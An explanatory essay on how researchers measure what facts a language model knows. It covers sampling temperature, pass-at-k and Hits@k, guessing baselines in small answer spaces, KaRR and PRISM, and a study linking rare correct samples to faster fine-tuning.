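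The 16 sampled answers per prompt came from the 40 most probable tokens at temperature 0.5. Together with the greedy answers, that makes 170 answers per fact. The classes are:

- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is correct under all ten prompts.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is correct under some of the prompts but not all.
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer is never correct, but at least one of the 160 sampled answers is.
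- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is correct.

HighlyKnown and WeaklyKnown facts made up 24 and 17 percent of the questions. A WeaklyKnown fact differs from an Unknown one only in having at least one correct answer among 160 samples. This is an any-of-k criterion with k = 160, so it depends on the temperature. If the model had the ten-answer distribution from the first example under all ten prompts, its greedy answer would always be wrong. The fact would be WeaklyKnown about 8 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 and 96 percent of the time at temperature 1, and Unknown otherwise.

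HighlyKnown has a different weakness, because it only requires the correct answer to be the most probable one. A model that assigns probability 0.30 to the correct answer and 0.10 to each of seven wrong answers is always correct under greedy decoding, but it is wrong in 70 percent of samples at temperature 1.

Exact match also adds some error to the Unknown class. The researchers examined 100 predictions that exact match had rejected and found that ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail.

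### Fine-tuning on each class

To test whether the classes are meaningful, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,142 examples from one class at a time, then measured its accuracy on test questions from all four. They recorded results when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the training data, and again after 50 passes, when the model had learned all its training examples. They also fine-tuned the model on the natural mix of classes.

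| Fine-tuned on | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, 50 passes | WeaklyKnown, 50 passes | Unknown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 17.2% | 2.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 12.2% | 3.2% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 14.8% | 2.5% |

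Training on Unknown facts for 50 passes lowered accuracy the most. The model then got only 55.8 percent of the HighlyKnown questions right, although it had answered them correctly under every prompt before fine-tuning. In a separate experiment that mixed known and unknown examples, the model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples it had learned. MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall result, although the researchers had expected HighlyKnown examples to work best.

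WeaklyKnown facts were closer to Unknown than their name suggests. Training on them for 50 passes also reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, to 73.5 percent. The any-of-k criterion classes these facts as known, but no fine-tuned version of the model answered more than 17.2 percent of WeaklyKnown test questions correctly.

The researchers took the low accuracy on Unknown questions, at most 3.2 percent, as strong evidence that most of those facts were unknown to the model. Using fewer than ten prompts to classify the facts raised this figure, so some facts that one prompt misses would be found with another. But accuracy is based on the answer that the fine-tuned model gives, so a fact that the model could produce once in 100 tries would also count as missing. The low accuracy shows that the Unknown class is useful for predicting the model's ordinary answers, not that the model has stored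 nothing about those facts. The experiments also used only one model, from 2023, and newer models may respond differently to fine-tuning.

### Splitting the unknown class

A model that gives seven different wrong answers is in a different state from one that gives the same wrong answer seven times. The first may have no idea, while the second may have learned something false. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, divide the unknown class on this basis. They ask each question seven times, once with greedy decoding and six times with sampling, and keep versions of the HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown classes. If no answer is correct, they measure confidence as the share of answers taken up by the most common one:

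- Unconfident unknown: all the wrong answers differ.
- May-confident unknown: some wrong answers repeat.
- Confident unknown: all the wrong answers are the same.

They then combine the classes into a score that gives 6 points for a highly known fact and 1 for a confident unknown, so a model that is consistently wrong scores lower than one whose wrong answers vary. Among the models they tested, from Qwen2 0.5B to GPT-4o mini, the more accurate ones also had a larger share of confident unknowns. Accuracy alone would not show this, because it counts all wrong answers the same.

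These classes depend even more on the settings than the SliCK classes do. With six samples, a fact needs a p of about 11 percent to have an even chance of counting as known, so many facts that would be WeaklyKnown under SliCK become unknown here. In the ten-answer example, all six samples give the main wrong answer 99 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, 53 percent at temperature 1 and 2 percent at temperature 2. For the same model and question, the fact therefore looks like a firm misconception at one temperature and like uncertainty at another.

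Fang and Tang acknowledge that the number of samples and the temperature could affect the classes. Their paper reports temperatures of 0.5 and 1 for two groups of models but labels both groups closed-source, so it is unclear which models used which temperature. One of their worked examples also contradicts their definition of the unconfident unknown class. It lists five answers to a question about the largest planet, including the correct one, Jupiter.

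### Ranking answers instead of sampling them

Instead of drawing k answers, a researcher can also check whether the correct answer is among the model's k most probable ones. This measure, Hits@k, always gives the same result for the same prompt, and temperature doesn't affect it when answers are single tokens. In the ten-answer example, the correct answer ranks second, so it fails Hits@1 and passes Hits@2 at every temperature.

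An answer's rank does not determine how likely it is to be sampled, however. A correct answer that ranks second with a probability of one in a million passes Hits@2, but a researcher would need about 700,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it. If 40 wrong answers each have a probability of 0.024 and the correct one has 0.02, the correct answer ranks 41st and fails Hits@10, but 50 samples at temperature 1 would include it 64 percent of the time.

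Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, used Hits@k to argue that models hold much more "submerged" knowledge than their answers show. On questions about well-known entities from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B answered 9.8 percent correctly with greedy decoding but scored 90.5 percent on Hits@100. Qwen2 1.5B, the smallest model tested, scored 1.2 and 75.3 percent.

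Those figures need careful reading because the method ranks single tokens, not whole answers. It counts a hit if any of the top k tokens shares at least three consecutive characters with the correct answer. The token "and" is therefore a hit for Finland, Ireland and Poland, "the" is a hit for Netherlands, and "199" is a hit for every year in the 1990s. When k is 100, a model can score a hit without any information about the subject of the question.

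The range of possible answers also matters, since 100 tokens could cover most of a short list of countries or languages but few of the possible personal names. The questions come from *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark with one question template for each attribute in its source databases. It excludes attributes that were vague, changed over time, belonged to one website or weren't text, but it does not filter by the number of plausible answers. Tao and colleagues report results by database and entity popularity, not by attribute, so readers can't separate questions with a few possible answers from those with thousands. They defend the measure by noting that it ranks models differently from accuracy, but a measure that rewarded common word fragments could also do that.

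Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. In the main text, Llama 3 8B has a Hits@5 of 57.9 percent on DBpedia, but the detailed results are 48.3, 42.4 and 36.9 percent for popular, less popular and obscure entities, which cannot average to 57.9. Hits@1, which the main text treats as standard accuracy, is given as 17.2 percent, well above the greedy accuracy reported for any of the three groups.

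In a second experiment in the paper, the prompt let models answer "unsure". When a model did so, the researchers replaced that response with the most probable informative token and let the model continue from there. This raised Llama 3 8B from 9.8 to 13.6 percent on the well-known entities, and Llama 3 70B from 11.2 to 23.0 percent. The gains are evidence that some refusals hide correct answers, but they are far smaller than the Hits@100 figures suggest. The method follows only one alternative token, so it could miss correct answers further down the ranking.

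Ranking whole answers would be a better deterministic counterpart to the any-of-k criterion. Cooper and colleagues do something similar for memorised text, using a version of beam search that returns complete continuations with their exact probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the acceptable continuations gives a lower bound on the probability of producing an acceptable one. For one passage, this bound was 89.4 percent of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, and it took about as much compute as 20 samples. The same method could give a lower bound on p for a factual question if the researcher can see the model's token probabilities.

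### When the provider fixes or hides the settings

Outside researchers often can't choose the sampling settings. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use a default temperature of 1.0, and several frontier models now reject any other sampling settings. The companies don't disclose the settings in their consumer chat products. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6, which it uses in its web interface, and a top-p threshold of 0.95. In the ten-answer example, DeepSeek's temperature would raise the probability of the main wrong answer above 99 percent, and truncation would then remove all the other answers, so the correct one would never appear.

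If a service fixes its sampling settings, an evaluator can still estimate p and pass-at-k for that service by repeating the same prompt, as long as the provider doesn't change the settings or the model between draws. But the evaluator can't obtain the greedy answer, and can't tell whether a missing answer was very improbable or whether truncation removed it.

An evaluator who knows the temperature can recover the temperature 1 probabilities of single-token answers if the service doesn't truncate. For samples drawn at temperature 0.5, this means taking the square root of each answer's frequency and rescaling. The correction takes far more data, because the correct answer in the example would turn up only about once in 2,000 samples at temperature 0.5, compared with once in 50 at temperature 1.

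*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for inferring hidden top-k and top-p settings from generated text, and tests it on production systems including ChatGPT. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) estimates the temperature first and then looks for truncation, including cases that combine top-k and top-p. The services examined have since changed. At best, these methods show where a service cuts off its distribution, but not whether the correct answer lies beyond the cut.

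### Which setting should be the default

Temperature 1 without truncation is the most defensible default for measuring what a model knows. Training adjusts the model's probabilities at temperature 1, so this is the distribution the model learned. Aboulalaâ notes that only plain sampling draws exactly from this distribution, and recommends it for studying the model itself. Using any other temperature requires the researcher to choose a value, and the first example shows how much that choice can change the result. Temperature 1 is also the default in the main commercial interfaces, which makes results easier to compare between open and closed models.

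The main objection to plain sampling is that it sometimes draws a nonsensical token, which can spoil everything after it. This is a much smaller problem for short answers than for long texts. If 3 percent of the probability at each step falls on implausible tokens, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain one, but a five-token answer will avoid them 86 percent of the time. For facts, the loss is therefore modest, and researchers can allow for it by drawing more samples, whereas more samples can't recover a correct answer that truncation has removed.

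Pass-at-k at temperature 1 is hard to compare across models. Later training on human preferences tends to concentrate probability on favoured responses, so a chat model may give a correct but less favoured answer a much lower probability than its base model does. A difference in pass-at-k between the two could then reflect how concentrated their answers are rather than what they have stored. Reporting the greedy answer alongside the sampled ones helps to show this. If both models get a fact right under greedy decoding but only one often gets it right under sampling, they differ in how they spread their probability.

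A company that wants to know what its users will see should test the settings its product uses, even if they truncate. A researcher who wants to compare new results with the SliCK classes has to use ten prompts and sample from the 40 most probable tokens at temperature 0.5, because changing any of these settings would move facts between WeaklyKnown and Unknown.

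## Correct answers by guessing in small answer spaces

Some part of p can come from guessing, whatever the sampling settings. A model with no information about a person can still answer "When was she born?" with a year and "What does she do?" with an occupation, and some of those answers will be right. How often depends on the answer space, the set of plausible answers to that type of question. A guessed birth month is more likely to be right than a guessed spouse, because there are only 12 months but billions of people who could be somebody's spouse.

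### Uniform guesses

Suppose a question has m plausible answers and a model picks one at random on each try, with equal chances for all of them. Each guess is right with probability 1/m, so putting p = 1/m into the pass-at-k formula gives

pass-at-k by guessing = 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

If a model guesses at random five times on a yes/no question, all five answers will be wrong in only 1 of 32 runs on average, so the model will meet the any-of-k criterion for knowing the answer about 97 percent of the time.

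| Question | Plausible answers | Samples | Random guesses pass | Different guesses pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 5 | 97% | 100% |
| Month of an event | 12 | 10 | 58% | 83% |
| Year within a century | 100 | 100 | 63% | 100% |

The formula also shows which questions are too easy to pass by guessing at a given k. At k = 1,000, uniform guessing passes at least half the time on any question with fewer than about 1,440 plausible answers. At k = 160, the number of sampled answers in the SliCK scheme, the limit is about 230. The world has roughly 200 national capitals, so uniform guessing would find the right one 55 percent of the time with 160 guesses and 99 percent of the time with 1,000.

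Stricter rules make it much harder to pass by guessing. On a question with five options, ten uniform guesses include the right option 89 percent of the time, but all ten are right only about once in ten million runs. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) therefore proposes counting a model as knowledgeable only if it answers correctly in all ten trials.

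Because a model can guess correctly when there are few possible answers, *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes counting a model as knowledgeable only if it answers correctly in all ten trials.

### Common answers and repeated guesses

Real answers are rarely spread evenly, and this makes guessing easier. Suppose there are 100 possible occupations, ten of which cover 7 percent of people each, while the other 90 share the remaining 30 percent equally. A model that knows nothing about a particular person could use its ten guesses in different ways:

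- Ten random guesses with equal chances for all 100 occupations include the right one 10 percent of the time.
- Ten random guesses in proportion to how common each occupation is include the right one 37 percent of the time.
- Naming each of the ten common occupations once includes the right one 70 percent of the time.

The second figure comes from a more general formula. If a share qᵢ of the questions has answer i, and each guess is i with probability gᵢ, the average chance of passing is

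Σᵢ qᵢ × [1 − (1 − gᵢ)^k]

The average doesn't show how much the pass rate varies between facts. A model that guesses occupations in proportion to their frequency passes 52 percent of the time for a person with a common occupation and 3 percent of the time for a person with a rare one. A researcher who applied the any-of-k criterion would conclude that the model knows the occupations of many actors and few geneticists, even though it knows nothing about any of them.

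The third strategy does better than the second because random draws can repeat answers that have already failed. For example, 100 uniform draws from 100 years produce only about 63 different years, while 100 different guesses cover them all. Naming the k most common answers, once each, gives the highest guessing baseline, which is the score reached by proposing k answers without using any information about the particular subject.

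### Enumerating the most common answers

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, used this strategy to test how much repeated sampling adds for models from 2023 and 2024. One result they wanted to explain came from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown and colleagues sampled thousands of solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of difficult mathematics word problems. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27 percent of the problems with one attempt but 57 percent with 10,000. This could mean that even tiny models have abilities that single attempts miss, or that 10,000 attempts are enough to hit many of the answers by luck.

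To separate the two, Yona and colleagues compared three ways of producing k answers:

- Model sampling draws k answers from the model. They drew 1,000 per question and used the subset estimate for smaller k.
- Enumeration proposes the k most frequent answers in the dataset's training set. The list is the same for every question, so this method ignores the question entirely.
- The mixture takes 1, 5 or 10 answers from the model and fills the remaining places by enumeration.

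The ten most common answers in the MATH training set are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10, and 85 percent of the top 100 are whole numbers. Counting up from 1 does about as well as enumerating the most common answers for roughly the first 100 guesses. After that, enumeration does better because its list also contains common fractions and negative numbers.

With 1,000 guesses, enumeration covered 73 percent of the 128 test problems, more than Pythia-160M solved with 10,000 attempts. All eight Pythia models, including the largest with 12 billion parameters, did worse than enumeration.

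To express this comparison as one number, the researchers rescaled each model's coverage:

normalised coverage = (model coverage − enumeration coverage) / (1 − enumeration coverage)

A model that only matches enumeration scores 0, a model that solves everything scores 1, and a model that does worse than enumeration scores below 0. At k = 1,000, the two Llama 3 models for which the paper gives exact figures scored well above zero:

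| Model | Sampling | 10 samples, then enumeration | Enumeration | Normalised coverage (sampling) | Normalised coverage (mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 94% | 87% | 73% | 78% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97% | 91% | 73% | 89% | 67% |

Yona and colleagues conclude that models either know an answer or can't do much better than guessing. Their evidence is that a mixture of ten model samples and enumeration recovers about 93 percent of the model's coverage with 1 percent of the sampling. That percentage is the mixture's coverage divided by the model's, so it includes problems that enumeration solves without a model. Sampling from the 70B model raises coverage 24 points above enumeration alone, and the mixture recovers 18 of those points, or 75 percent. For the 8B model, the share is 67 percent. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples, but full sampling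 from the 70B model still solved about eight more of the 128 problems than the mixture did.

### Results on factual questions

The second half of the study used 128 questions from EntityQuestions, spread evenly over its 24 relations. For each question, the enumeration list came from the training answers for the same relation, so a question about a footballer's position got a list of positions. The researchers tested two Gemini models and two Gemma 2 models, gave each five worked examples from the same relation, and sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 0.7.

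Enumeration overtook all four models at large k, and the mixture did better than either method alone. The results differed by relation, because the number of distinct training answers ranges from 52 for sports players' positions to 9,608 for people's children. For Gemini Flash, enumeration did better than sampling on the two relations with the fewest distinct answers but worse on the two with the most.

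Despite these results, the models seem to have known something about the subjects, since adding a few of their answers to the enumeration list would otherwise hardly have helped. In most of the relations that the researchers examined separately, the mixture beat model sampling even with very few model answers. The first few samples therefore often contained knowledge that the list lacked, while later samples added less than the list did.

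The comparison also favours enumeration in two ways. Every guess on the list is different, while a model repeats answers, and does so more often at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1. The list also draws on thousands of training answers, whereas the model gets only five examples. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the first point and suggest that methods that produce more varied answers might beat their baselines by a wider margin.

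They also say that enumeration works only for tasks with short, structured answers, can't be applied directly to free-form text, and can underestimate guessing. For example, the answer to "Which land mammal has the longest tail?" is the giraffe, which is rare among the training answers in that question's dataset, but someone could still find it by listing land mammals. They sampled 1,000 answers per question instead of the 10,000 in the earlier study, which they say does not affect their conclusions.

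### Checking the reasoning

In mathematics, a person can also check the reasoning that a model writes out. Yona and colleagues examined ten solutions in which Pythia-12B reached the right answer and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one of the nine, the model was asked how many miles a cyclist had ridden. It derived the equation 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and was marked correct because the answer happened to be 5.

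Ten solutions from one weak model are a small sample. When Brown and colleagues checked 105 solutions with correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on easier problems, more than 90 percent had valid reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. They had people check solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models, and the problem persisted however many solutions they sampled. Pass-at-k was especially vulnerable. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it looked far better than a method that picks one solution with a scoring model, but the gap shrank once people had checked the reasoning.

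AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses have a 23 percent chance of including the right one. Flawed reasoning doesn't always mean that a model guessed. Wang and colleagues also counted solutions as flawed if they skipped essential steps, which a model could do because it remembered the answer. They did not test models trained to produce long chains of reasoning, and they could not check solutions by hand on a large scale.

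A short factual answer such as "geneticist" contains no reasoning to check. Researchers who want to exclude lucky guesses from tests of factual knowledge therefore have to choose questions whose answers are hard to guess, adjust the scores, or look at how the model's probabilities change.

### Choosing questions with many possible answers

The simplest remedy is to ask questions whose answers are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues did this in *Inside-Out*. They call a question easy to guess if there are relatively few possible answers and the same answer can be right for many subjects. Capitals and occupations are easy to guess by this standard, but spouses are not, because a spouse is usually unique to one person. With 1,000 samples, uniform guessing would pass about 10 percent of the time among 10,000 possible answers and about 0.1 percent of the time among a million.

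Of the four relations the researchers kept, only spouse clearly avoids both problems. Many artists share a record label, many products share a manufacturer, and many books share an author, so a model could sometimes be right by guessing a common label or company. A question that contains a clue is also easier than the number of possible answers suggests. The researchers removed questions that contained the reference answer, but the B58 question passed because its reference answer is "Volvo Buses" rather than "Volvo".

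Restricting the questions also limits what a study can conclude. The restriction leaves four of the 24 relations in EntityQuestions, so the results don't show how well models know birthplaces, occupations or locations, which people often ask about.

### Subtracting the guessing baseline

Another remedy is to keep the easy questions and correct the score, as normalised coverage does. The correction follows from a simple model. Suppose that a model knows a share s of the facts and always passes on those, and that it passes on the others at the guessing rate b. Its coverage is then s + (1 − s) × b, and solving for s gives

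s = (coverage − b) / (1 − b)

Normalised coverage therefore equals the share of known facts only if the model guesses as well as the baseline on the rest. Suppose a model knows 20 percent of the facts and repeats one wrong answer for each of the others. Its coverage is 20 percent at any k. If enumeration reaches 73 percent, the model's normalised coverage is −196 percent. A negative score shows that sampling the model is a worse way to find answers than listing common ones, but it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

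The correction also becomes unstable when guessing usually succeeds. On yes/no questions with five samples, the baseline is 97 percent, so knowledge can raise the pass rate by only 3 points. In a test of 100 such questions, a single extra pass would raise normalised coverage by 32 points. Avoiding such questions or using a smaller k is better than relying on the correction.

Recent benchmarks apply the same kind of correction where the format fixes the chance of guessing correctly. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model's judgements agree with its own earlier answers, then rescales the result so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, corrects each question for its number of options and keeps negative scores to show when a model does worse than chance. It also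 checks the correction with a baseline that uses no language model, which scored close to zero on the first two levels (+4.3 and −0.2 percent) but +6.2 percent on the third. The paper traces the third-level score to one question template with too generous a margin for error.

The format of a factual question doesn't reveal how often a model would guess the answer correctly. One way to measure that rate is to withhold information the model needs. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about collections of documents, tested six models without showing them any documents and told them to guess if necessary. Chance alone would have given the right answer to about 3 percent of the questions, because some were yes/no questions or offered two options. But the models were right more than half the time on those types, which suggests that they already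 knew some of the answers. Such a baseline therefore mixes guessing with knowledge. Closed-book questions come without documents, so the information to withhold is the subject of the question.

Even a perfect guessing baseline corrects only the average across facts. If normalised coverage is 60 percent, a researcher still can't tell which of the passing facts the model knows and which it guessed.

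### Comparing the answer with and without the subject

Dong, Xu and colleagues, in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, presented a measure at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 that works fact by fact. They call it KaRR, for Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio. It treats a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an object o, such as Shakespeare, occupation and playwright, and asks how much more probable the object becomes when the prompt specifies the subject and the relation:

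KaRR_s = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

KaRR_r = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

KaRR = √(KaRR_s × KaRR_r)

The first ratio compares the probability of "playwright" after "Shakespeare worked as a" with its average probability after the same words about other people. The second compares the same probability with the probability of "playwright" after other statements about Shakespeare. The measure adds up the probabilities of different names for the same thing, such as "playwright" and "dramatist", or "Shakespeare" and "Swan of Avon". A fact counts as known if its KaRR exceeds 22. The researchers chose this threshold so that the share of facts known by GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, matched human judgements on 200 facts.

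Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.30 for Shakespeare's occupation, 0.01 on average for other people's, and 0.005 after other statements about Shakespeare. The ratios are 30 and 60, and KaRR is about 42, so the fact counts as known. Now suppose it gives "America" a probability of 0.30 as one person's birthplace, 0.25 on average for other people's, and 0.01 after other statements about that person. The ratios are 1.2 and 30, and KaRR is 6. Both answers have a probability of 0.30, but "America" scores lower mainly because the model gives it nearly the same probability for other people.

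To test whether their measure, KaRR, resists guessing, Dong and colleagues made false facts by replacing true answers with ones that GPT2-XL favoured when the prompt named no subject. A rule that accepted a fact if its answer was among the model's top ten classed 64.3 percent of the false facts as known, compared with about 17 percent of the real ones. KaRR also classed about 17 percent of real facts as known, but only 1.9 percent of false ones. On a separate set of 410 facts, KaRR's scores agreed with human ratings better than any alternative's did, although the correlation was moderate (a Kendall's τ of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement).

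The test was especially difficult for the top-ten rule because it used the answers that the model favours when given no subject. The ratio may not be the only way to exclude these guesses. A simpler measure, the average probability of the answer over several prompts with a threshold of 0.13, accepted none of the false facts but only about 7.5 percent of the real ones.

KaRR also misses guesses based on a subject's name. Dong and colleagues point out that a model can call the actor Jean Marais a native French speaker because his name sounds French. Suppose the probability of "French" is 0.90 for Marais, 0.10 on average for other people, and 0.01 after other statements about him. The ratios are 9 and 90, and KaRR is 28, so the fact counts as known even though the name alone could produce these probabilities. The false facts that Dong and colleagues use can't reveal this problem because they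 test answers that are common for every subject, not answers that a particular name suggests.

The measure also handles only facts with one subject, relation and object, and it needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A researcher without access to the probabilities could estimate them by sampling, but the ratios would be imprecise. If an answer appears in 1.2 percent of samples for one subject and never in 1,000 samples for other subjects, the second rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, so the ratio of the two rates could be as low as 4.

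### Separating recall from heuristics

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, deal directly with guesses based on names. Their example is the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model might answer "Sweden" because it has learned where the author was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Their method, PRISM, builds a separate dataset for each model with examples of four situations:

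- Generic language modelling: the model continues a text without stating a fact.
- Guesswork: the model gives an answer of the right type, but not consistently when the wording changes.
- Heuristics recall: the model gives a consistent answer based on a superficial cue, such as a name.
- Exact fact recall: the model gives a consistent and correct answer, no cue explains it, and the subject is well known enough for the model to have learned the fact.

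An answer counts as consistent if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five differently worded prompts. Filters then detect overlap between the subject and the answer, names that suggest the answer, and prompts that favour the answer whatever the subject. The researchers measured how well known a subject is by its Wikipedia page views in 2019. For the heuristics examples, they generated fictional people, so the model could not have learned anything about them.

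Some earlier research treated every correct answer as recall. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models retrieve facts. They found that 510 of the answers (42 percent) probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

The four categories also correspond to differences inside the models. When the researchers disrupted and then restored parts of a model's computation, the middle layers mattered most at the end of the subject's name for exact recall, but not for heuristics. A small classifier trained on such measurements picked the right category 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent by chance. The models were GPT-2 XL (2019) and two versions of Llama 2 (2023).

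PRISM is less suitable for deciding whether a particular fact is known. The researchers built it to collect clear examples of each category and don't claim to classify every answer. They describe the filters as leaky, and they had none for clues in the names of things other than people. The filters can only show that a model might have used a heuristic. If a model knows where Astrid Lindgren was born but also associates her name with Sweden, the filter will exclude the fact from exact recall. The consistency rule also excludes facts that a model produces only rarely, which a large k is meant to find.

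### Informed guesses and partial knowledge

A model can use a person's name to make an informed guess at their nationality. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) compares models at this task. It gives the ending "-ovich" as a clue to Slavic origins, but notes that "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) has a language model recall famous people with the same name and takes a vote on their nationalities. For someone called Tanaka, the model might recall the politician Kakuei Tanaka and conclude that the person is Japanese, so the guess relies on real knowledge about other people.

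Partial knowledge can greatly increase pass-at-k. Suppose the question is which town someone was born in, and there are 10,000 plausible towns. A model with no information that draws 100 uniform guesses has a 1 percent chance of finding the right one. If it knows or infers that the person is Swedish, and guesses uniformly among the 200 of those towns that are in Sweden, the chance is 39 percent, even though it knows nothing more about the town than its country. With a baseline that ignores the subject, the whole difference would count as knowledge of the birthplace.

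Whether this is an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A test of whether the model has any information about the subject should use a baseline that leaves the subject out, as enumeration and KaRR do. A test of whether it knows the particular fact should use a baseline that includes everything except that fact, including the person's name, nationality and period. No general method can produce this second baseline, because related facts often imply one another. For example, a person's nationality and employer may be enough to infer where they live.

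Some newer studies try to identify these cases. Calderon and colleagues test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can answer questions about it, and they classify some facts as inferred rather than stored. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) relates a model's accuracy to how often each fact occurs in its training data. If accuracy is unexpectedly high for facts that never occur there, the model may be making educated guesses from related facts, or the text search may have missed some mentions.

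A practical control would combine the fictional subjects of PRISM with the comparison in KaRR. For each question, a researcher could replace the subject with several invented ones that carry the same clues and measure how often the model gives the same answer. The invented subjects would be people with Swedish names for "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" and vehicle designations beginning with "Volvo" for the B58 question. If the model answers "Volvo" for the invented vehicles at least 1.2 percent of the time, its rare correct answers about the B58 are lucky generations, meaning they were no more probable than guesses made without information about the subject. The control would require many more samples per question, and it can't remove clues that come from real knowledge about the subject, such as a person's nationality.

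## Evidence that rare correct answers reflect stored knowledge

If one correct answer in 50 comes from an association the model has stored, that association should have effects outside the 50 samples. For example, the model should learn the fact faster when trained on it, and it may answer correctly more often when it can reason first. Researchers have looked for both effects.

### Learning speed in an ontology study

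In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) measured how fast a model learns facts that it already occasionally gets right. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024. The facts were term codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. For example, the code for ataxia is HP:0001251. Each term has exactly one code, so grading is simple.

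The researchers chose 800 terms, from common to rare, and sampled 50 answers from the model for each term's code at temperature 1. If any of the 50 was correct, they credited the model with "latent knowledge" of the code, which is the any-of-k criterion with k = 50. They then fine-tuned the model on all 800 term-code pairs for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data), with five differently worded prompts per term, and recorded the first epoch at which greedy decoding gave the right code for each term. Greedy decoding gave the right code for 22 terms (2.8 percent) before training, and the model had learned 71.9 percent of the codes by epoch 20.

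| | At least one of 50 samples correct | No sample correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to learn the code | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Fastest learning | 21.1% of codes per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

Codes answered correctly in at least 10 percent of samples were also learned faster, taking 1.0 epochs on average, compared with 3.4 for codes answered correctly less often. If a single correct sample were only noise, neither difference should appear.

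Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also estimated a hazard ratio, which compares how likely the model is to learn two kinds of fact in the next epoch if it hasn't learned them yet. They give the ratio for latent knowledge as 2.6 in the abstract and 2.72 in the results table, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.98 to 3.73. The ratio changed during training, so the reported figures are averages over the 20 epochs. There is a larger discrepancy in the discussion, which gives the shares of codes learned as 100 and 60 percent instead of 98.4 and 69.7.

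Fifty samples sort the facts only roughly. A code that the model produces 1 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of appearing at least once, so the group with no correct samples must include some codes that the model could have produced. This probably makes the measured difference smaller than the real one.

### Objections to the ontology study

The comparison would be unfair if it included codes the model already gave under greedy decoding, because these need no learning. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi say they removed these codes at epoch 0. However, the average of 1.0 epochs has a reported spread of 0.4, which is hard to explain if the earliest possible time is epoch 1. Some codes may therefore have counted as learned at epoch 0.

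This can't explain the whole difference. The reported percentages imply that about 60 codes had at least one correct sample. Even if those included all 22 codes that were correct at the start, each counted as zero epochs, the other 38 would average about 4.6 epochs, still far below 11.4.

Popularity is a more serious alternative explanation. A model may learn a common code faster because it has often seen that string of digits, whether or not it connects the code to the right term. The analysis controls for how often the term and the code appear in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, and for how many diseases the ontology's curators have linked to the term. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning with these controls, but they are only proxies for what was in the training data.

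Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but that ranking depends on the units. The ratio for latent knowledge, 2.72, compares codes that had a correct sample with codes that had none. The ratio for disease annotations, 2.42, is for an increase of one standard deviation. Two terms two standard deviations apart in disease annotations would differ by a factor of 2.42², or about 5.9, which is larger than the ratio for latent knowledge.

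Random guessing would rarely produce the right code. The ontology has 18,961 terms, so 50 uniform guesses among their codes would include the right one for about two of the 800 terms in the study. But a model might also produce codes that are common in biomedical text, whatever the question. If it picked uniformly from 50 common codes, each would have a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples. If all 50 codes belonged to terms in the study, about 32 terms would pass, which is half the number that actually passed.

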